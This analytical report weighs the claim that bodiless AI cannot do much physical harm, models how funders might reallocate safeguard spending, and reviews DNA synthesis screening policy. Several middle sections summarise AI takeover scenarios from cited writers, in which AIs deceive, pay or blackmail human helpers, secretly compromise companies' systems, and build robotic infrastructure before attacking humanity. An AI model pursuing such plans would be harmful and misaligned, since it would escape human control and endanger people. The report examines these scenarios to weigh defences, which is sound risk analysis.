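# Which AI safeguards gain importance if autonomous robots are discounted as a threat

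## The embodiment argument and the threats it discounts

Warnings about catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) usually describe a system that becomes more capable than the people who run it and then acts against their interests. One of the oldest objections is that an AI model is software running on a server, with no arms or legs, so it cannot do much to the physical world, however well it writes or reasons. This report calls the claim that lacking a capable body limits how much harm an AI system can cause the *embodiment bottleneck*. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay by the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky on his blog Cold Takes, lists "How can AIs be dangerous without bodies?" among the objections he hears most.

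The software developer Maciej Cegłowski illustrated the point in a 2016 talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, by joking that Stephen Hawking, for all his brilliance, could not talk a cat into a carrier. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) was still repeating the joke approvingly this June. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, responded to the talk by arguing that some abilities are very general, and that whatever lets humans outdo mice at building submarines and particle accelerators also helps with strategy and invention, and so with winning conflicts. This argument answers doubts about intelligence better than doubts about bodies, because humans also use their hands to build submarines.

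People still disagree about whether the bottleneck is real. This report assumes for the sake of argument that it is, and examines which safeguards would then matter more and which less. The answer depends on which of two things the remark about arms and legs means.

### The cognitive version

On the *cognitive version*, a system without a body lacks real understanding, goals or agency. A precursor to this view is *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a paper the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Dreyfus argued that computer programs leave out three human ways of handling information: drawing on a background one is not attending to, telling the essential from the accidental, and tolerating ambiguity. He sorted intelligent activity into four types and thought programmers could capture only two of them. He thought the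 other two would require a wholly different kind of computer, and the only known prototype was the brain.

Dreyfus made the body central in his later book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He suggested that a "brain in a bottle" might fail in new situations because being in a situation at all depends on practical activity. In one of his examples, someone reaches for water, gets milk, and for a moment tastes neither. The drinker recovers by finding a new whole that the sensations fit into, and the setting of a meal makes milk a more likely guess than gasoline. Dreyfus argued that a computer has to work from fully specified details up to the whole, that the calculation becomes unmanageable, and that adding wheels and manipulators would not help.

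Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew a more hopeful conclusion from a similar premise. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) proposed the "physical grounding hypothesis", which holds that an intelligent system needs representations grounded in the physical world. It gets these through sensors and actuators (the motors and grippers by which a machine moves things), not typed input and output. He reasoned that moving and sensing must be the hard part, and that language and expert knowledge come fairly easily afterwards, because evolution took more than three billion years to get from single cells to humans, while writing is only about 5,000 years old. His own robots were modest. Two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, each used a single chip of 256 logic gates to chase a moving object and stop short of hitting it.

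Brooks later applied this outlook to fears of AI catastrophe. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), he told worried readers to relax because they misjudged how far engineers were from building "volitional or intentional" machines. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) discusses a recent Brooks essay on Alan Turing and embodied intelligence.

The embodiment argument is now aimed at large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn mainly by predicting text. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, told an audience in Paris in July 2026 that such models do not understand the physical world. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reported that he cited as evidence the lack of domestic robots and of any machine that matches a house cat. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes him calling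 language models "completely useless, essentially" on signals such as video and industrial sensor readings.

The cognitive version of the argument claims much less than it did in Dreyfus's time. He wrote that no one knew how to begin making a machine that transcribes speech, and that further progress was unlikely. Phones now do this routinely. LeCun concedes that language models can pass the bar exam and write code, and code is a sequence of symbols, which he thinks these models handle well. A critic who accepts this cannot doubt an AI system's hacking skill on the ground that it lacks physical experience. The doubt has to rest on the system having no aims of its own.

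### The actuator version

According to the *actuator version*, a system may be clever, but robots are too weak, too few or too clumsy to carry out its plans. The writer Sarah Constantin has moved most of the way from the first version to this one. In *Rethinking AI*, she withdraws her earlier scepticism and expects the industry to create "bona fide 'minds'" sooner or later, but she still thinks that mastery of the physical world has to come through interaction with it.

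Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, has held a form of the actuator view for years. Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) summarised an article of his that gave five reasons against a machine takeover. The first, that genuine intelligence takes more than raw computing power, belongs to the cognitive version of the argument, so one writer can use both versions. Lee put more emphasis on dexterity in a later article in his newsletter, Understanding AI. He wrote that few if any robots are dexterous enough to fix overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers, and that nobody can control the world without manpower, infrastructure and natural resources. Brooks (2025) makes a related argument about humanoid robots' hands.

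Lee tested the view on Karnofsky's scenario. Suppose an AI has a trillion dollars and the virtual equivalent of a million workers, and wants to build an army. In most of the developed world, it needs a permit to build a large factory, and the local authorities will want to meet the chief executive. Recruits with the right skills will work out what they are building, and some will report it. On a deserted island, the AI needs to build a port and an airport before it can build a factory. It could accumulate small arms in small secret workshops, but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war.

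In a discussion on Understanding AI, he also granted that a million fast AIs could design a rocket much sooner than a human team could, but said somebody would still have to build it and fly it to test the design. A reader objected that engineers put up new kinds of skyscraper without first watching prototypes collapse. They disagree partly about how far existing data covers a new design, a question that probably has no general answer.

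Better robots would weaken the actuator version. Dreyfus's argument would survive them.

### Five routes to large-scale harm

A *route* is a path from an AI system's output to large-scale harm. Of the five routes below, some require a machine with its own aims, some require a human with bad aims, and some require only an error.

*Autonomous robots* are the threat in the *Terminator* films, whose story requires a machine with its own aims. Armed machines can also kill on a human commander's orders or by mistake. Butterick, in *Domination*, quotes a US congressman who dismissed "an army of evil robots" while arguing for light regulation. Butterick agrees that the army is outlandish, arguing on economic grounds that a hostile AI would have no reason to manufacture humanoid soldiers when simpler and cheaper methods exist. He calls belief in the robot army the Skynet fallacy, after the AI in the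 films. His argument is a reason to discount the robots, but not the possibility of a hostile AI.

In *biology*, the clearest threat is a malicious person who uses AI to make or release a disease agent. An AI with its own aims might do the same through people who do not know its purpose. Error plays a smaller role, though one of Lee's readers described a case where well-meaning users ask for something powerful and neither they nor the system foresee the side effects.

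*Cyber* harm can start from any of the three. Human attackers are the obvious source. For self-directed AI, a commenter in *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* (2014), an online forum thread, imagined an AI that breaks into one computer and uses what it finds there to reach many more. For error, another of Lee's readers pointed out that bugs and viruses need no agency. Software can also break physical things without a robot, by misdirecting machinery that people have already connected to a computer. The Stuxnet program did this to Iranian nuclear centrifuges, reportedly ruining a fifth of them. A sceptic in the forum thread replied, fairly, that wrecking centrifuges is far from taking useful control of a nuclear programme.

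*Persuasion* covers fraud, propaganda and recruitment. A campaign may serve a human's aims or an AI's, and one with a badly chosen target can do damage that nobody wanted. Lee doubts that an AI pursuing its own aims would succeed, since it starts with no friends and cannot meet anyone face to face.

*Delegation* means that an institution hands decisions, or the power to carry them out, to an AI system. This can cause harm through error alone, even if nobody attacks anyone and the system doesn't want anything. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* describes an extreme form, in which people voluntarily give AI systems more and more power until the systems control the future. Its author expects this even if engineers make each system do what its user and developer want.

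| Route | What the harm needs | Actuator version | Cognitive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous robots | In the familiar story, a machine with its own aims; otherwise a human commander or an error | Discounts the route | Discounts robots that act for themselves; leaves human command and error |
| Biology | Usually a human with bad aims; possibly a machine with human helpers | No discount: people do the laboratory work | Discounts the machine plotter; leaves human misuse |
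| Cyber | Any of the three | No discount: the target equipment is already connected | Discounts self-directed attacks; leaves human attackers and runaway programs |
| Persuasion | A human or a machine with bad aims; sometimes only an error | No discount: the listener acts | Discounts the machine's own campaigns; leaves propagandists and fraudsters |
| Delegation | Only an error | No discount: staff and existing systems carry out the decisions | Discounts deliberate power-seeking; makes error look more likely |

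The actuator version discounts only one row because, on the other four routes, a person or another machine can already carry out the action. A laboratory technician can pipette, a pump responds to its controller, and a clerk can send a payment that the software has approved.

The cognitive version applies to more rows of the table but discounts less of each. It discounts the self-directed part of every route, which is most of the problem for anyone who mainly fears a machine with plans. It does not discount human misuse, because the human supplies the goal and the judgement and the system needs only skill. A model with no grasp of matter might also give poor laboratory advice, but this would have to be measured and cannot be inferred from the model's lack of goals.

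A person who accepts the cognitive version of the embodiment argument has more reason to worry about delegating decisions to a language model than a person who thinks the model understands its work. LeCun, quoted by Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, cannot understand why anyone would build agentic systems, which take actions as well as answer questions, if those systems cannot predict the consequences of their actions. If he is right, a hospital or bank that lets a language model decide cases has given the decisions to a system that cannot predict their consequences.

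### People as hands

The standard reply to the actuator version is that people can carry out physical tasks for a machine, just as Hawking could have asked somebody else to pick up the cat. A *human-mediated route* is one in which people carry out the physical steps, whether they are willing, paid, deceived or following procedure.

People were already making the reply by June 2014, when the forum thread on takeover mechanisms collected suggestions on MIRI's behalf. The opening post retells a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, in which an AI orders biological materials by mail and finds one person who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled" into handling them. The story then turns to molecular nanotechnology, and the post asks for alternatives that ordinary scientists would expect within fifteen years. Commenters proposed an AI that runs a very successful business, and one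 that gives such good advice that anyone who ignores it falls behind.

Others in the thread were unconvinced. One wrote a parody set in 1920, in which an AI conquers the world by doing arithmetic over the telephone. In a more serious objection, a commenter wrote that an AI chief executive might negotiate a merger, but questioned whether it could hire scientists and tell them to mass-produce nerve gas.

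Karnofsky's 2022 essay developed the reply further. In it, AIs recruit allies through deception, threats or genuine promises, and the allies rent servers and property for them. He asks readers to imagine a vast and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the Internet, and thinks we should worry about them. Lee's readers gave more everyday examples. One earns money from remote jobs and could use it to hire people in cities he will never visit. Another pointed out that warehouse workers already follow software instructions about what to pack, so an AI would not need to recruit them.

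Lee's factory is still a good answer to part of this reply, because questions are more likely when more people are involved and the task looks stranger to them. One technician filling an ordinary order may never have reason to ask any, but thousands of workers assembling weapons for an unknown customer will ask many. The reply is therefore strong for routes that need only a small, familiar physical step and weak for secret armies.

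*Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023) tries to avoid the difficulty by having the robots built openly. It argues that the stories about AIs paying people to mix proteins are probably wrong, because a takeover needs no such exotic technology. In its scenario, an AI adviser wins the trust of the company that runs it, secretly compromises the systems of rival companies, and encourages everyone to automate. Firms and governments then build the robots and drones themselves, because automation is profitable and their competitors are doing it. The scenario assumes a hostile and vastly superhuman system from the start, so it will not persuade anyone who holds the cognitive version. It also still relies on robots at the end. One commenter argued that the essay therefore concedes the case for regulating uses instead of intelligence, because the AI depends on robot factories, killer drones and virus laboratories,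 and people who kept control of those could stop it before the last step.

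## How discounting one threat changes the ranking of the others

Suppose a foundation has a fixed sum to spend on protecting people against all five routes, and its staff conclude that robots are too weak to carry out an AI system's plans. They will want to move money out of robot controls. Where it should go depends on whether the other four routes are still as dangerous without capable robots, which the embodiment argument does not establish.

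### A simple allocation model

A *route weight*, written w, is the probability of harm by a route multiplied by the size of that harm. A 10% chance of an event that kills 300 people and a 1% chance of an event that kills 3,000 both have a weight of 30 expected deaths. Let x be the amount the foundation spends on safeguards against the route. In the model, this spending has a value of w × ln(x), where ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more slowly as x grows. Raising x from $1 million to $2 million adds about 0.69 × w. The foundation would have to raise x to $4 million to add the same amount again.

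Returns diminish mainly because people tend to do cheap, effective things first. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) predicts that benefits grow with the logarithm of resources in fields made up of many unlike problems, such as research or lobbying for policy changes, and cites data on drug approvals and historical research progress in support. Cotton-Barratt argues that the expected benefits of work on a single problem often follow roughly the same curve if nobody knows how hard the problem is. If a safeguard might as easily take $1 million to develop as $10 million or $100 million, every tenfold increase in spending adds about the same chance of success.

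On a logarithmic curve, the next dollar spent on a route is worth w/x. If w/x is higher for biology than for cyber defence, moving a dollar from cyber to biology is an improvement, so the best split of a fixed budget makes w/x equal on every route. Each route's share of the budget is then its w divided by the sum of all the weights. *Concave and convex altruism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that when two causes have identical diminishing returns, a funder does better by giving each the average amount than by giving one more than the other.

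In this example, the weights are invented: 30 for robots, 25 for biology, 20 for cyber, 10 for persuasion and 15 for delegation. They add up to 100, so each weight is also the route's best percentage share. If we accept the actuator version of the embodiment bottleneck and cut the robot weight by 90%, 3 points remain for risks such as a human commander misusing existing robots. The weights then add up to 73, and the best shares become about 4% for robots, 34% for biology, 27% for cyber, 14% for persuasion and 21% for delegation.

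The other four routes have each gained 37% in share, but none has become more dangerous. Biology still has a weight of 25. This matters if the foundation can raise more money or hand some back. If it counts one unit of money as worth one unit of prevented harm, it should spend on each route until w/x falls to 1, where x equals w. It would spend 25 on biology both before and after the discount, and hand back the 27 it no longer needs for robots. So anyone who dismisses robots and concludes that biosecurity deserves more money is assuming either that the budget is fixed or that the routes affect each other.

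The exact percentages also depend heavily on the assumption that returns are logarithmic. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy treats returns to its grants "as logarithmic by default", perhaps largely for convenience. For GiveWell, which evaluates charities, it has used a curve that flattens more slowly. On that curve, the best spending is proportional to w raised to the power 2.67, so after the discount in the example, biology would get 53% of the budget, cyber 29% and robots 0.2%. The order of the routes is more trustworthy than the shares because it is the same on both curves. But even the order assumes that safeguards work equally well on every route. It can be better to fund a cheap rule that works than an expensive one that barely does, even if the cheap rule protects against a smaller threat.

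The cognitive version of the embodiment argument discounts only the part of each route that is due to self-directed machines. If that part were the same fraction of every route, all the weights would shrink by the same proportion and the shares would stay the same. The shares change only if the fraction differs between routes, and it is probably larger for robots than for delegation.

The table below starts from the same invented weights and varies the assumptions. *Displacement* means that an attacker or a system shifts to other routes when one route closes or is unavailable. *Dependence between routes* means that one route can cause its full harm only if another route is also open. The last column accounts for doubt about the bottleneck. Each cell gives the weight, with the best share of a fixed budget in brackets.

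| Route | Before the discount | Discount only | With displacement | With dependence | 70% credence in the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 30 (30%) | 3 (4%) | 3 (3%) | 3 (5%) | 11.1 (14%) |
| Biology | 25 (25%) | 25 (34%) | 29.8 (34%) | 16 (28%) | 25 (31%) |
| Cyber | 20 (20%) | 20 (27%) | 23.9 (28%) | 12.8 (23%) | 20 (25%) |
| Persuasion | 10 (10%) | 10 (14%) | 11.9 (14%) | 10 (18%) | 10 (12%) |
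| Delegation | 15 (15%) | 15 (21%) | 17.9 (21%) | 15 (26%) | 15 (18%) |
| Total weight | 100 | 73 | 86.5 | 56.8 | 81.1 |

### Displacement

The displacement column shows the result if half of the 27 points removed from robots move to the other four routes in proportion to their weights. This adds 13.5 points to routes with a combined weight of 70, so each grows by about 19%. Their shares are almost the same as without displacement because all four grow by the same proportion. But each route now has more harm to prevent, so a foundation that can set its own budget should spend about 19% more on biology, for example.

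In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, the economists Enders and Sandler (1993) measured how terrorism shifted between kinds of attack after airports in the United States and elsewhere installed metal detectors in early 1973. They analysed quarterly counts of transnational attacks from 1968 to 1988 using vector autoregression. This method models several series together and lets each affect the others, so it can detect a rise in one kind of attack that follows a fall in another. They found that the detectors reduced skyjackings but increased kidnappings, hostage sieges, and assassinations.

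Later writers quote effect sizes from a 2012 update by the same two researchers. As reported in *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11* (Gaibulloev and Sandler, 2019), skyjackings fell by just over twelve a quarter, while other hostage-taking rose by about four a quarter in the short run and just over five in the long run. Between a third and two-fifths of the lost skyjackings were therefore replaced by other hostage-taking. Incidents with casualties rose much more, by 8.83 a quarter in the short run and 12.38 in the long run. Skyjackers before 2001 seldom killed anyone, and many of the attacks that replaced skyjackings were bloodier. Since a route's weight includes the size of the harm, a count of incidents can understate how much weight has moved.

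Other estimates of the shift are higher. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database, summarises a 2006 review of five airport security studies, which found about 6 fewer hijackings per unit of time and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, with no statistically significant change in the total. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they are not very independent. A University of Alabama press release, *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, describes Enders's finding as one-for-one substitution, which does not fit the figures of twelve and four in the later update. The assumption that half the weight moves therefore falls within a wide range of estimates. The other routes in the example would grow by 13% if a third of the robot weight moved and by 39% if all of it did.

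*Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99* (Enders and Sandler, 2001) explains the shift with a model much like the foundation's. Attackers divide limited resources among methods until the expected gain from another dollar is the same for each. When a government makes one method harder, the others become relatively cheaper. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) adds that skyjackings and other hostage-taking are substitutes because both can bring ransom, the release of prisoners and wide media coverage. Some attackers also found ways to keep hijacking planes. By the end of the 1970s they were getting plastic guns past the detectors, and in the early 1980s hijackers threatened passengers with bottles of supposedly flammable liquid.

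Displacement does not always happen. Gaibulloev and Sandler describe a study of American drone strikes in Pakistan in which attacks fell in the districts hit without rising in neighbouring regions. Strikes kill attackers and disrupt their groups, whereas a metal detector leaves them free to try another kind of attack. This fits the 2001 paper's advice to make every kind of attack harder at once, for example by cutting off resources or gathering intelligence on planned operations. The nearest equivalent for AI is a *model-level control*, a rule on how developers train, test or release a model, because it can take effect before anyone has chosen a method of attack.

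The airport evidence applies only partly to robots, because metal detectors closed a method that attackers were already using, whereas the embodiment bottleneck, if it is real, has always existed. People with bad aims have therefore been choosing among the other routes all along. An analyst who estimated the biology weight from their behavior has already counted them, and adding 19% for displacement would count them twice. The correction is right only for an analyst who first assumed that attackers would divide their efforts among all five routes, including robots, and then learned that robots were unavailable.

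Displacement also requires someone who can switch from robots to another route. A hospital that relies on a faulty system isn't looking for a substitute for robots, so delegation should receive little of the displaced weight. If all 13.5 points go to biology, cyber and persuasion, the weight on those routes grows by about 25% and delegation's share of a fixed budget drops from 21% to 17%.

### Dependence between routes

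In the 1993 data, Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced attacks in their "diplomatic incidents" category along with skyjackings, although no detectors protected the diplomats. Economists call activities that rise and fall together complements. If the other AI routes are complements of the robot route, discounting robots also lowers the weights of those routes.

If 40% of the harm from biology and cyber needs robots to complete it, as in the dependence column, each of those weights falls by 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%, because the bottleneck removes 90% of what robots can do. Biology drops from 25 to 16 and cyber from 20 to 12.8. Delegation keeps its weight of 15 and overtakes cyber, with 26% of the budget against 23%. It would do so whenever more than about 28% of cyber harm depended on robots.

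The main argument for dependence is that an AI system needs people to keep it running. Its chips need electricity, and people run the power stations, repair the cables and make replacement chips. A system that killed all of these people would soon lose its power supply. To keep running without them, it would first have to build machines that can do their work, which it cannot do on the actuator version.

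*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* concludes that any AI that means to kill everyone and then run the planet needs an infrastructure that works without people. Its scenario assumes a world without superintelligence or microscopic self-copying machines. An AI takes over one country through people it controls, builds a large robotic economy there, and only then attacks everyone else with pathogens, nuclear weapons and drones. Building that economy might take about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty, and this is when other countries could most easily discover the plan and strike.

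Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, has estimated how soon AI might meet the requirement. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she defined a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to maintain power plants, mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and put up new buildings. She thinks such a population is more likely than not within ten years.

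Lee, who holds the actuator view, disagrees. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate how many people an AI population would need if it could direct them through cameras and earpieces. Lee accepts that this could work in theory a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, though he hopes people would refuse to take part. He thinks it would need far more than thousands of workers, because a modern economy depends on small tasks in many places. If an essential resource comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. He adds that chip factories run on unwritten knowledge, and if all their staff vanished, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart them. Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people. She would like researchers to track the number, since a few thousand coerced workers would be much easier to control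 than a million.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, reached a related conclusion by asking how an AI could kill everyone if it tried. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he lists four requirements: the system must aim at extinction, control the physical means, persuade people to help and hide its actions, and be able to carry on without human support. The last is necessary because the system would have to keep acting after society collapsed to kill off the species. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

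This applies to the last stage of one kind of catastrophe, and the 40% in the example depends on how much of the total harm belongs to that stage. One could get that figure by supposing that machines with their own aims account for half of the biology and cyber weights, and that extinction accounts for 80% of the harm from those machines. People may reasonably disagree about both numbers. The first matters because a human terrorist doesn't need robots to keep servers running, and neither does an AI indifferent to its own survival. The second is partly a moral question. Going from 99.99% dead to 100% adds a tiny fraction to the number of deaths but removes every later generation, which some people count as most of the loss. Someone who counts only the deaths will find that the harm from the biology route depends very little on robots.

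An AI might also not need to kill everyone, or not need to hurry. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and keep firm control while still relying on people for key physical work. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to Vermeer, argues that an AI already in control could order one part of the population to kill another, and would have billions of years to finish. People could do the killing in that scenario, but the AI would still need machines to replace the last of them. Those machines may not have to be robots in the usual sense. Cotra suggests that very capable systems might direct human laboratory workers to develop small self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological, before ordinary robots are good enough. Lee thinks this might take decades.

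Discounting robots can also lower the value of cyber defence. RAND warns in a paper on robotics and advanced AI that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, and adds that existing good practice in securing computer-controlled machinery could reduce the risk. Some spending on cyber defence therefore already protects against robots, and that protection is worth less if robots are too weak to do much damage.

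Displacement raises the weights of the other routes and dependence lowers them, so whether a route gains or loses weight depends on which effect is larger for a given attacker. A person who wants to cause mass death and cannot use robots may turn to a pathogen. An AI that wants to outlive humanity cannot make the same switch, because the pathogen would kill the people who keep its power running. With both effects at the strengths in the example, a route gains weight if less than about 21% of its harm depends on robots, and loses weight if more does. Biology probably gains if most of its weight comes from human misuse, and may lose if the main fear is an AI that plans to replace people.

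### Partial credence in the bottleneck

Few people are certain that the embodiment bottleneck is real. Suppose the foundation's staff think it is 70% likely to be real. The robot weight is 3 if it is real and 30 if it is not, so the average weight is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 30, or 11.1. The model can use this average directly because the value of spending, w × ln(x), is proportional to w. It then allocates about 14% of the budget to robots, which is slightly more than persuasion gets and more than three times what robots would get if the staff were certain the bottleneck was real.

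Robots start the example as the largest threat. They fall below biology once credence in the bottleneck passes about 19%, below cyber at 37%, below delegation at 56%, and into last place at 74%. A mild form of the embodiment argument is therefore enough to move robots out of first place, but ranking them last requires considerable confidence.

Dependence also has less effect when credence is partial. At 70% credence, the biology weight falls only to 18.7 and the cyber weight to just under 15, almost level with delegation, so the change in ranking that dependence caused under certainty nearly disappears.

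Informed people differ widely on how soon AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. His median is fifty years, with a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Self-sufficiency is a very demanding milestone, and robots could do serious harm long before they could run a chip industry unaided. Lee's forecast is therefore a poor guide to how much confidence to place in the bottleneck, and may make it look more secure than it is. Timing also matters, because a safeguard that takes ten years to build should be designed for the robots of ten years from now.

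### How much money the discount frees

So far the foundation has started from the best split for its original weights, with 30% of its money on robots. A real funder may start from a different split. Suppose it was spending only $2 million of a $100 million budget on robot controls, again an invented figure. A 90% cut would free $1.8 million, and the four other programmes would each grow by less than 2%.

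The cut would also be a mistake by the model's own standard. Even after the discount, the best share for robots is about 4%, or $4.1 million, so the funder was spending too little on them even before the discount. Taking away the $1.8 million loses 3 × ln(10), or about 6.9 points of value on the robot route, and adds only about 1.3 points across the others. The embodiment argument can justify giving robots less than somebody thought they deserved, but whether they should get less than they do now depends on how much they get now. Similarly, a legislature that has spent two afternoons on robots gains at most two afternoons for biosecurity by giving them up.

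## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Once robots are discounted, biology has the largest weight in the example above. The most developed safeguard on the biological route is screening orders for synthetic DNA. A machine builds this DNA from a written sequence of chemical letters (nucleotides), without copying an organism. Laboratories often order it online by uploading a text file, and the supplier mails them a vial.

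Screening fits the embodiment argument closely, because if an AI system can do little to the physical world by itself, a harmful design does nothing until somebody makes it. The company that synthesizes the DNA is well placed to stop that. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, calls these companies "the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists". Harmless designs also have to be made before they can do anything. In August 2026, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI had helped them design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria (Hindustan Times, *Silicon meets DNA*). They confirmed that the viruses worked by making them and watching them kill bacteria.

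DNA synthesis may therefore be a *chokepoint*, a step that many paths to harm must go through and that few suppliers control. A supplier can run the same checks whether the order comes from a terrorist, a deceived technician, or an AI system using someone else's name. In Yudkowsky's story, the AI orders its biological materials by mail, the step that screening is meant to control. So screening is useful on both the actuator and cognitive versions of the argument.

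Screening may also work better than the allocation model assumed, which is a better reason to fund it than the discount on robots. The model assumed that safeguards work equally well on every route, but if physical steps are hard for an AI system to get around, a control on a physical step should work better. That would justify more spending on screening even by a funder whose budget is not fixed. However, the embodiment argument shows only that some physical step is necessary. Whether an attacker has to buy DNA from a supplier that screens orders depends on biology and on the market.

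### How a supplier screens an order

When an order arrives, software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. It checks every stretch of a set length, which was 200 nucleotides under the US government's 2024 framework. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a stretch counted as a *sequence of concern* under that framework if its best match was an agent on a government control list, unless an unregulated organism had the same sequence. The exception is needed because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless ones.

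The supplier also checks the customer. Under US health department guidance, summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, suppliers should verify that each recipient of a sequence of concern is legitimate, and everyone involved should keep records of the transfer. The guidance extends these checks to makers of benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in a customer's own laboratory.

If the software finds a match, a person reviews the order. Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the sequence. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, but the sequence alone cannot show why a customer wants it. If the supplier still has doubts after the review, it should report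 the order to the authorities. It should keep a record in every case.

Many suppliers already screen orders voluntarily through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Gammack calls the arrangement largely an honour system. Screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a competitor that skips it may win the order.

### The US policy of November 2026

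US policy on screening has mostly reacted to events. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and private organisations began working on ways to prevent misuse. The government's 2024 framework still relied mainly on suppliers vouching for themselves. On 13 October 2026, it was due to start covering sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. Early that month, Ram noted that the guidance suppliers needed for this had not appeared.

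On 5 November, the White House replaced the whole framework with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), which covers both DNA and RNA. Two biosecurity specialists at the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative describe its terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Anyone who receives federal money for life science research, directly or through another recipient, will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from "Adherent Suppliers".

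To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Companies can meet these conditions jointly, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, and the health department will publish a list of those that do. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test screeners and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them.

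NSTM-6 sets stricter rules for benchtop synthesizers than the 2024 framework, which covered sales of the machines. It requires the machines to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also links compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. These penalties are serious enough that a university will probably stop its staff from buying elsewhere. They hardly affect a supplier that sells only to private customers, because NSTM-6 does not apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals.

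The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days and reach full force in October 2027. Biologists interviewed by Science welcomed the policy but found several gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the Science article. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT found some key wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the synthesizer rules apply only to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to take back older ones but does not require it.

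A future president could also revise the policy, because Congress did not pass it.

### Congress and other countries

Two bills would extend screening to the rest of the US market. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, on 29 January 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, and would set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. It covers every provider selling to US customers and includes audits and adversarial tests, according to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. The House bill, H.R. 10197, is bipartisan.

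Neither bill had become law by 12 November 2026, when NTI urged their sponsors to merge them and aim for enactment early in the next Congress. If the bills don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. NTI's proposal would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to write binding rules, so universal screening is unlikely before 2028 even if Congress acts quickly. Other members have introduced rival bills, and California is considering a state law. Support comes from suppliers such as Gammack's and from the signatories of GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

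The United Kingdom published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. It has since put £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, whose aims include keeping AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The European Commission proposed binding screening rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. China's Biosecurity Law of 2021 requires buyers of listed equipment and biological agents to register their purchases and bars individuals from buying them. This is a check on customers, and its coverage depends on what is listed.

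US rules could affect screening abroad without a treaty. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that if suppliers must screen orders to sell in the United States, many foreign suppliers will have a commercial reason to do so. NSTM-6 gives them a weaker reason than the bills would, because a foreign company that ignores it loses only its federally funded customers.

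### Why coverage matters

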